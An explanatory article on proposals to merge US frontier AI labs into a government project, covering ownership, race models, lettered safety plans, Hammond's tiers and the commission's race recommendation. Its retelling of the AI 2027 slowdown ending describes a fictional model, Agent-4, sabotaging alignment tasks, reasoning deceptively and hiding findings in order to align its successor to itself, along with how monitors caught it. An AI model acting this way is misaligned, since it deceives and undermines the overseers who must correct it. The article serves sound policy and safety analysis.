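# Merging US frontier AI labs into a government project in order to slow AI development

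## What a merged government project would be

A handful of private American companies, known as frontier labs, train the world's most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers and policy writers have proposed joining several of these labs into one project directed by the US government. Supporters fall into two groups with quite different aims. One group wants a single authority that could slow or pause frontier research and use the freed computing power for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The other wants the United States to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work.

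Both groups talk about "the project" or "nationalizing the labs", phrases that cover arrangements that would work very differently. A merger combines several labs' staff, models and compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) under one direction, whoever owns the result. A government project is a single frontier effort that the US government directs but does not necessarily own. Nationalization transfers ownership of a company to the state, and a government could nationalize a lab without merging it with anything.

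### The trouble with slowing down alone

The safety argument for a merger is that a lab that slows down by itself delays frontier AI only until a competitor catches up. Suppose, hypothetically, that Lab A is three months ahead of Lab B, also American, and a year ahead of the best foreign project. A finds warning signs in its newest model and stops for six months to study them. B keeps working, catches up after three months, and by the end of A's pause has a model more capable than anything A has built. A's pause has delayed the frontier by three months, and the people now in the lead may never have seen the warning signs. If A and B were one organization, it could stop for nearly a year before the foreign project caught up.

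A leader's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level of capability. A leader *spends* its lead, or "burns" it, as many writers put it, when it deliberately slows down for safety work while rivals catch up. A lab acting alone can spend only its lead over its closest rival, domestic or foreign. A merger removes the domestic rivals, so the merged project can spend its lead over the closest foreign rival.

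Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the same difficulty in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The labs are startups with commercial incentives, and Aschenbrenner feared that competition could push all of them straight through an intelligence explosion, the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems did the research that improves AI. The United States might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, but the Western labs would have to coordinate to do it. By 2026, employees of the labs had written an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier development. In his commentary on the letter, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that pacing would take cooperation "between companies and ultimately between governments", and warned that it would be too late to start once the need was obvious.

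How much a merger would add to the leader's lead depends on whether its nearest rivals are American, and they might not be. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. By August 2027 the Chinese project, DeepCent, is two months behind. The other American companies are further back, releasing systems in July that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. Merging the American companies at that point would remove only the more distant competitors, and the lead over DeepCent would stay at two months unless the extra chips or better security widened it.

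### Who owns the labs, how many there are, and who sets the pace

The phrase "nationalize the labs" covers three things: who owns the labs, how many separate frontier projects there are, and who decides how fast those projects go. Any one of these can change without the others.

Ownership is the easiest aspect to isolate. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that, if investors lose faith in the two companies, the government should turn them into agencies that produce AI as a public good. Their product work would come under public management, much as in the national laboratories, and would be managed separately from the operation of their computers. Congress would oversee them more rigorously than venture capitalists have. The proposal justifies the transfer on grounds of financial failure and public benefit. The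 two agencies could still compete with each other afterwards, developing AI as fast as Congress was willing to fund.

Labs could combine into fewer projects without changing owners. Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) in a national effort, and thinks this need not involve literal nationalization.

A single project could develop AI quickly or slowly. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), grant that a single project would at first sight have much less reason to race, since it would have no Western competitor. But teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation could temper racing among separate projects. In *AI 2027*, China centralizes its AI research in order to go faster. Its companies first share ideas, then share model weights (the numbers that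 make up a trained model), and finally divide tasks among their data centers.

A government could slow AI development and otherwise leave the companies alone. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo's list of useful policies includes a limit on how companies divide their compute, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. AI progress depends heavily on compute, so this limit would slow it. A lab that had been using half its chips for research would be left with two fifths of its previous research compute. Its shareholders would still own it, and its competitors would be under the same rule.

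Governments can also take control gradually. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the theft by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and a Defense Department contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. This is soft nationalization, in which a government increases its control over private labs through contracts, rules and orders without taking ownership. OpenBrain keeps its owners, still has American competitors, and does not slow down.

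Control over the pace of development matters most to anyone who wants a slowdown. Ownership and the number of projects matter to the extent that they affect who can order a halt and whether another lab can continue despite it.

### Forms a merger could take

The most complete form of merger is a state-owned laboratory. The government would buy or take the companies, and their researchers, models and data centers would pass to one public body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how something close to this could be organized. It assumes that the US government has brought the development of AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, into one project under its direct control. A board of technical experts would have binding authority over key decisions, such as training a new model. The board would oversee internal auditors, a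 group that estimates the risk of catastrophe, a division that follows the progress of rival countries, and a safety and alignment team. That team would have a separate sub-team for each research agenda, because nobody yet knows which will work. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable.

Public ownership would provide that kind of control most directly. The government would own the labs it might order to pause, and no shareholder would lose money from the pause. But the government could own the labs without running them. It owns most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, while universities and companies operate them under contract.

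Aschenbrenner envisions a looser arrangement, a joint venture between the cloud computing companies, the AI labs and the government, set up through defense contracting or something similar. The Defense Department would deal with it roughly as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would appropriate the money, which Aschenbrenner puts in the trillions of dollars. The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure location. The labs could remain private on paper, but the venture would be "functionally a project of the national security state". Aschenbrenner expects the companies to regain their commercial freedom once the most dangerous period is over, and points out that Boeing built long-range bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

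A joint venture would probably be easier to start than a state laboratory, because nobody would have to buy the companies out. But it would be harder to stop, because the partners would still have investors who expect returns, and the power to call a halt would depend on the founding contracts or statutes, whose terms Aschenbrenner does not specify.

The most limited form of merger would move only the chips. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares a contingency plan in August 2027 to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. It would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%, while the other American companies' combined share would fall from about 50% to roughly 20%. *AI 2027* adds in a note that the plan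 would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, though the government might win them over by bringing them in.

Hastings-Woodhouse reaches a similar conclusion through legal analysis. A government that controlled the distribution of computing resources might effectively ban frontier training outside its own project. This could resemble nationalization even though no company had changed ownership. How far the law allows this is disputed.

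A transfer of compute would leave other labs without enough chips to overtake the chosen company, but it would not by itself make that company slow down. Unless the government attached conditions to the chips, the company's executives would still decide whether to pause, and they would have up to two and a half times the compute and less competition. In *AI 2027*, the officials want the plan ready in case America's lead comes under threat, so its purpose there is to speed up development.

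Writers often compare these designs to the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret wartime program under Army command. Apollo, which put people on the Moon, was run by NASA, a civilian agency, and Congress funded it openly. Private contractors did much of the work in both. Someone who calls for "a Manhattan Project for AI" therefore indicates something about secrecy and command, but doesn't specify who would own the labs.

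### Plans A to D

Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation, complained in December 2025 that people jump between such designs without much discussion of how a country would get into or out of one of these institutions. In his guest post *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written for the AI Futures Project (the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*), Marsh instead used a set of lettered plans. Each letter stands for a whole strategic situation, including who has agreed to slow down and how much time that gains. The letters are now common shorthand in AI safety writing, but none is specific to a merged government project.

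Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had published a version two months earlier. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks the plans by the political will they require and gives the lead time available for safety work under each.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and yields about ten years. Plan B has the US government on board but lacks that cooperation, and yields one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems in a way Greenblatt concedes may be "janky". In Plan D, the company as an institution has agreed to almost nothing. A small team inside it gets limited compute to reduce the risks, and there is almost no lead to use. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying and the main task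 is to create political will. The estimated chance of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

A government that merged the leading labs would be trying to move from Plan C to Plan B, which by these figures means going from a few months to a year or more. Greenblatt does not count on this happening and concludes that people working on the problem should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

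Marsh's Plan B is close to Greenblatt's but more specific. The government backs the effort without a strong international agreement. The United States builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable AGIs it can still control, and uses the lead to have those systems do alignment research. It coordinates with willing AGI projects and sabotages unwilling ones, including Chinese projects. In Marsh's Plan C, the government does little, and one or more companies that are somewhat worried about alignment gather as much compute and power as they can to buy time for later. Companies could also merge under Plan C, but privately.

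Marsh also mentions a law that would let the federal government consolidate compute. Marsh lists it among measures that would improve the American position if there were no deal with China, and regards such measures as risky and escalatory.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the method as slower research, more transparency from the labs, and power spread across more companies and countries. A merger would conflict with spreading power, and Kokotajlo says a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible.

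In *AI 2040*, a US president in about 2029 chooses among lettered plans, which Kokotajlo explained in his 80,000 Hours interview. The D in Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing", and under it the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, the government imposes guardrails modest enough that the United States still beats China, which limits the delay to a few months. Plan B is Plan C plus an attack on Chinese AI capability, possibly including sabotage. Plan A is a deal with China. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists these four and a fifth, Plan S, or "Shut It All Down".

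| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | Marsh, December 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Strong international cooperation; about 10 years | US–China agreement with verification | Verified US–China deal; superintelligence in 2040 |
| B | US government secures 1–3 years | "Burn the lead": government backing, a lead of a year or more, sabotage of unwilling projects | "Fight China": spend the lead and attack Chinese capability |
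| C | Leading company spends its own 2–9 months | Companies lead, with limited government involvement | "Burn the lead": modest government guardrails, a few months at most |
| D | Small team inside a company; almost no lead time | Private labs race | Companies race by default |
| Other | E: hardly any effort | None | S: shut everything down |

"Burn the lead" was another name for Plan B in December 2025, but it belongs to Plan C in *AI 2040*. Plan B includes sabotage of Chinese projects in both versions. Plan C changed more, from something companies do largely on their own to a policy a president chooses. A government project that merged the American labs, used their lead to work on alignment and left China's projects alone would therefore be closest to Plan B in the 2025 versions and to Plan C in *AI 2040*.

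## The case that one project could slow down where several companies cannot

A merger would let the American labs pause for as long as their lead over China lasts, not just the leading lab's lead over its American competitors. In the early part of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, and in mid-2026 China's DeepCent is about six months behind. OpenBrain alone could stop for roughly three months before the first competitor caught up, while a merged American project could stop for roughly six.

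A merger would also bring the chips under one management. Alignment research needs compute, and a company that moves chips to it has fewer left for staying ahead. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute. If it gave half of that to alignment, it would have no more than DeepCent for everything else. Taking over its competitors' data centers would raise its share to 50%, and it could then give half to alignment and still have two and a half times DeepCent's compute for other work. A single project could decide this once, while five separate companies would each have to make the decision, and each would do better by letting the other four go first.

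Separate companies could agree to pause, but each would have to believe that the others had really stopped, and a single company outside the agreement could undo it. In a single project, whoever orders the halt also controls the data centers' schedules, can read the logs of what the chips are doing, and can dismiss a manager who ignores the order, so nobody has to inspect a competitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes a national race to superintelligence, concedes that one project would be easier to halt than several.

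Each part of this argument can fail independently. The extra time disappears if the closest rival is Chinese, as DeepCent is by August 2027. A director who can order chips moved to alignment can also order them moved back. An easy halt is useful only if the person with the authority to order it wants one. The argument shows that a merged project would be able to slow down, which several competing companies might not be, but the project might never use that ability.

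### A model of the race

The reasoning predates OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, uses a small mathematical model to show how much safety a team would give up to finish first, and how that depends on the number of teams and how much they dislike each other.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

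A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, since a victory by either side turns out well with probability *s*, and the team prefers its own good outcome to a rival's by *e*. Cutting the corner therefore gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway,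 and in those cases it has now added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, the teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

In this case, adding teams increases the risk, because each team has less chance of winning and so has less to lose by being reckless. More enmity between teams also increases the risk. A larger *μ* reduces it, because a team's score then depends more on skill and less on skimping on safety.

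Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everybody's. The table applies their formulas to five teams (say, four American labs and one Chinese project) and to the two that would remain if the American labs merged. It sets *μ* at 1, so dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

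| What teams know | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk of disaster at either level of enmity. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of *μ* or *e*, but the drop in risk supports a merger. Armstrong and colleagues write that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

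The case in which every team's capability is known is probably closest to the present situation, since labs release models that their competitors can test. It is also closest to the idea of spending a lead. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of full safety, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A larger lead therefore lets the team take more precautions. When *μ* = 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

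Even in the model, merging does not always reduce risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. If *μ* is large, this effect outweighs the pressure of competition. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a risk of about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

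The model leaves out several things that matter in a real merger. Teams choose a safety level once, so the model cannot represent a project that stops for six months and then restarts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a version in which the race unfolds over time, and others in which teams are unsure how safe their systems are or have only a vague idea of each other's capabilities. Each team is also a single decision-maker, which rules out the rivalry between groups inside one project that Hadshar and Davidson worry about. Finally, a successful AI counts as a good result for the winner, whatever the winner does with it.

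The model also omits the gain from pooling resources, which makes mergers look worse than they should. It draws a merged team's capability from the same range as any other team's, but four labs that pooled their researchers and chips would probably be further ahead of the remaining rival than a single lab would be, and a bigger lead would allow more safety.

The model's treatment of enmity matters more, and it favors mergers because every team feels the same enmity toward every other, and the level does not change when teams combine. An American state project and a Chinese one might well be more hostile to each other than Anthropic and Google DeepMind are now. Suppose a merger cut the number of teams from five to two but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. According to the table, the risk would fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew anyone's capability, and from 72% to 67% if teams knew only their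 own. If everybody's capability were known, it would stay at 67%. Armstrong and colleagues list merging into joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, alongside building trust between nations and sharing technology. That is reasonable when the hostile parties merge with each other, but a merger of American labs would leave the most hostile pair, the American and Chinese projects, separate.

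### Hammond's tiers

Samuel Hammond proposed which training runs a merged project should restrict and where they should happen, details that can't be derived from a mathematical model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, published his proposal, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, in 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Hammond would have the government compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to cooperate in a public-private venture. The Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee it. The companies would disclose their plans to the project in confidence, agree on safety protocols and work together on alignment. They would otherwise remain separate businesses. Hammond would merge only the most dangerous part of their work and separate it from the rest with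 three tiers modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories.

Green covers low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models. Companies could continue this work without interference, and Hammond expected nearly all commercial products of the time to qualify. Orange covers medium-risk research, such as building models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company doing this would have to disclose its plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its model weights to itself. Red covers high-risk research, which Hammond compares to "gain of function" experiments, in which biologists deliberately give a virus new abilities.

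The largest training runs would fall under Red, and companies could conduct them only in secured, government-owned data centers. These would have no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. Each company could do its own Red work there under official supervision. The companies would follow a shared roadmap for creating and testing the most powerful models yet.

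Negotiators would set the boundaries between tiers with advice from experts. Hammond suggests using the compute in a training run to estimate risk, because it is easy to measure. But a more efficient training method can produce the same capabilities with less compute, so the thresholds might have to fall when somebody discovers one. The rules on disclosing medium- and high-risk research would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

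Hammond's thresholds would also have had to rise. The Orange tier starts just above GPT-4, and by late 2026 every frontier lab has models far more capable than that. If the thresholds had stayed where he set them, ordinary commercial models would now need confidential disclosure and outside audits. Somebody would have had to keep renegotiating the thresholds, and the companies taking part would have had an interest in the result each time.

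The government-owned data center is the part of the plan that is useful for a slowdown. Its operator could stop a training run by declining to schedule it, because the run could not legally happen anywhere else. A regulator who wants to stop a run on a company's own premises has to find out about it, prove that it breaks a rule and perhaps win in court. The operator would also know what every participating company was training, which would eliminate much of the checking that separate companies find hard.

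Hammond did not want that power in order to slow AI development, and explicitly contrasts the proposal with calls for a pause. Hammond points out that the original Manhattan Project was trying to master the atomic bomb, not delay it. People usually use the analogy in the same sense. Levin and Maas (*Roadmap to a Roadmap*, 2020) define a Manhattan-style AI project by its massive funding and strategic urgency, and expect a state to start one when it believes that money can greatly shorten the time to AGI. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US economic output.

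Hammond wants the government to pay for models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some it has reason to think are dangerous. Researchers would then learn what such models can do years before anyone could sell them. They could also deliberately train models to misbehave and study the results, which Hammond considers too risky for a private company. The cost looked small at the time because GPT-4 had cost at most about $200 million to train, compared with $24 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project.

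The project might itself create the superintelligence it was meant to study. Hammond accepts this risk, but would rather find out under controlled conditions, where researchers have some chance of catching an unfriendly AI in the act. If alignment proves extremely hard, the project could also supply solid evidence for "shutting it all down". Hammond's plan could therefore lead to a halt, but only after the project had built the dangerous models. A government that wanted to slow down sooner could keep the tiers and the data centers without building the larger models.

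### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down. The slowdown ending is the most detailed account of a merger helping to slow AI development, and it begins well before the merger.

By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is doing most of the company's research. Its predecessor, Agent-3, which monitors it, detects that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 *improves* their performance on some alignment tasks, as though the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that its reasoning often involves deception and AI takeover. The alignment researchers write a memo, and the safety team wants to suspend Agent-4, but the company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

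In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and OpenBrain's power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of government officials and executives. The President had rejected nationalization in February, after tech industry leaders said it would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. The committee hears both sides and votes 6–4 to slow down.

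OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask them all the same questions about their earlier work. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict each other. OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to interpret the inner workings of AI models, and had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

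In November the company trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. This makes it weaker than Agent-4, which could speed up AI research 70-fold, compared with 20-fold for Safer-1. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can read its reasoning, so they would notice if it plotted against them, and they can see how its training went wrong.

In *AI 2027*, the merger happens only at this point, when DeepCent is catching up and the President wants to protect what remains of the lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to the 50% foreseen in the August contingency plan. The United States has about 70%, but the remaining 20% is in small clusters, serves critical purposes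 or is otherwise too hard to collect and secure.

The competitors' chief executives cooperate with the transfer because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record and want to keep their own power. They accept token payments and file no lawsuits, and in return they and much of their staff join the project.

The merger gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute, which allows it to regain its lead. The committee had already decided to slow down before the merger, when OpenBrain was a single company and its American competitors were still at work. The merger does not preserve the lead, and by December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar capability. By February 2028, OpenBrain's third safer model speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent. The merger is not the only reason for the recovery, because American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent,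 are by then slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

The alignment work also benefits. Hundreds of alignment researchers join the project and use Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which *AI 2027* describes as both aligned and readable. Safer-2 checks Safer-3, which is harder for people to follow. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent and arrives in April 2028.

The forecast for the racing ending puts superintelligence in December 2027. The slowdown, including the vote, the merger and the new line of models, therefore delays it by about four months. In February, Safer-3 sets out the President's options, including a deal with China, and the President chooses to race and win. In April, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is too close. A real treaty comes only in July, after superintelligence, and the AIs on the two sides do most of the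 negotiating.

The project ends up under the enlarged Oversight Committee, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules, and its formally approved orders override those of individual leaders. Some members have already fantasized about taking over the world. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, so that nobody can secretly use a superintelligence to plot against the others.

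In *AI 2027*, the committee allows a mostly fair presidential election in November 2028 and gives both parties similar access to AI. Afterwards, it could come under pressure to hand its power to Congress and eventually to the public, or it could use its AIs to keep that power indefinitely. *AI 2027* calls both outcomes plausible and leaves open which one follows.

Kokotajlo and colleagues present the ending as a story about what might happen, and state more than once that it is not a recommendation. They endorse choosing to slow down over racing, but not many of the story's other decisions, and they consider its technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. They write that success in the story depends partly on luck and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". The story can show how the parts of a merger might fit together, but it is not evidence that they would, because it assumes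 the alignment work succeeds.

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction", proposes an agreement between the United States and China. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. About 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. If verification on that scale works between the United States and China, it should also work between two companies in California, so a merger would be less necessary for verifying a pause.

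### Public ownership without a slowdown

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, also wants the government to take over the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few oligarchs should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. The argument is unrelated to any lead over China.

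Much of the column is about who gets to decide which risks are acceptable. Ackerman attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. Ackerman says the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman also cites an Anthropic researcher who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade but still works at the company. People outside the labs can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or are marketing ahead of a stock market listing, but they have to live with the consequences either way.

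Some readers took the column as a call to bail out the companies. One pointed to France, which paid companies huge sums when it nationalized them in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, answered that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman calls the matter a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and names the Defense Production Act as the means.

This is the same law that the President uses in *AI 2027*, but there the government gets the executives' cooperation by giving them seats on the committee. Ackerman would offer them neither seats nor money, so he would face the lawsuits that the fictional President avoids. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A long court fight would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted a merger in time to stop a dangerous training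 run. It matters less to Ackerman, who wants to make the American left comfortable with taking industries away from their owners.

Ackerman's argument is about who should own AI. It does not by itself imply a slowdown, because a public owner could develop AI just as fast. A government that agreed AI was a weapon of mass destruction might even decide it needed the weapon before anyone else.

Public ownership could still make a slowdown easier. Schneier on Security observes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared what corporations would do with AI, and that market incentives turned both into the kind of corporation their founders feared. A public lab would not face that pressure, and voters who wanted it to stop could at least vote out the officials responsible.

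Public opposition and a government role in the project might not be enough to slow it down. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, most of the public wants AI development to stop by March 2028, and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. The government already has seats on OpenBrain's oversight committee, but the company builds a superintelligence the following month. During the election campaign, the opposition candidate proposes putting the AIs under the control of Congress. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and wins the election easily.

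## The case for a national project built to win

In November 2024, a bipartisan commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government project to build AGI before anyone else. Supporters of such a project mostly want speed and security. It would use much the same tools as a project meant to slow AI down: government contracts with the leading labs, priority access to chips and power equipment, guarded data centers, and a chain of command that ends with elected officials. Whoever controlled these tools could pause a training run or start a bigger one. A government that would never merge the labs to slow them down might still merge them to beat China, so it matters whether the project's planners have also planned how to stop it.

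### The commission's recommendation

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report contains 32 recommendations, and this one comes first among the ten that the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report.

They asked for two measures. The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. A company that wins a multiyear contract can start building a large data center knowing the government plans to keep paying for it. The second was a "DX rating" for AI-related goods, which is the higher of two priority levels the Defense Department can give an order. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated and ordinary commercial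 ones. A factory that makes electrical transformers, for example, would have to supply the AI project before a power company if it could not supply both on time.

Neither measure would merge the labs. The government could sign contracts with several of them, and they would still compete, but with more money and faster deliveries. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

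The full report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends the project, and it gives no evidence that China was running an AGI project. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told reporters that China was racing toward AGI. The report's summary describes heavy Chinese subsidies for AI, alongside subsidies for chips, batteries and robotics, which is evidence of an industrial policy. Kuiken's argument did not depend on evidence of a Chinese project. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. This assumption is reasonable when facing a dangerous rival, but it would justify a race whatever China was doing.

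The recommendation has no provision for stopping. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" to confront. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency. The project would also lack a clear end point, because the commission defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the best human minds at every task.

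The idea soon had other supporters. In a 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. Congress has not created one. Its most serious AI proposals as of December 2026 were three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would set up a national project. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were "far from consensus" on the government's role, and proposed another commission to work it out.

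Schriver now chairs the China commission, and Kuiken is vice chair. The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), AI, chips and data security were the main themes of the report's 30 recommendations.

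### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project five months before the commission recommended one. OpenAI had fired him that April. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He then founded a fund to invest in AGI and launched it alongside his essays. In *Situational Awareness* he presents the project mainly as a forecast. He thinks the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, and that the open questions are when and how competently.

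Aschenbrenner argues that security alone would be almost enough to make a government project necessary. A startup cannot protect its models from a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing them a top priority. To have a chance, it would have to vet its researchers, monitor them constantly, move them into rooms built for classified work and restrict their freedom to leave. It would also need physical protection for its data centers. He thinks only the government can provide much of this.

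His other main reason is that superintelligence would be safer under the government's chain of command than under a company's. The chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government without the employees' help, because AI would be doing most of their work. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. The labs' special governance arrangements, in contrast, "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress was not told about the Manhattan Project.

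The point about employees applies to governments too. Officers can refuse an illegal order only if it has to go through them, and a government project would automate its staff as thoroughly as a company would. Senate confirmation would help choose the people in charge, but it would do little to restrain them afterwards.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become alarmed about AI around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI hacked critical systems or somebody discovered Chinese spies in the labs. He expected the government project to be under way by 2028 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. He based these dates on how governments behaved in earlier emergencies. In late February 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP to deal with Covid. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. After Einstein's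 letter to the president in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

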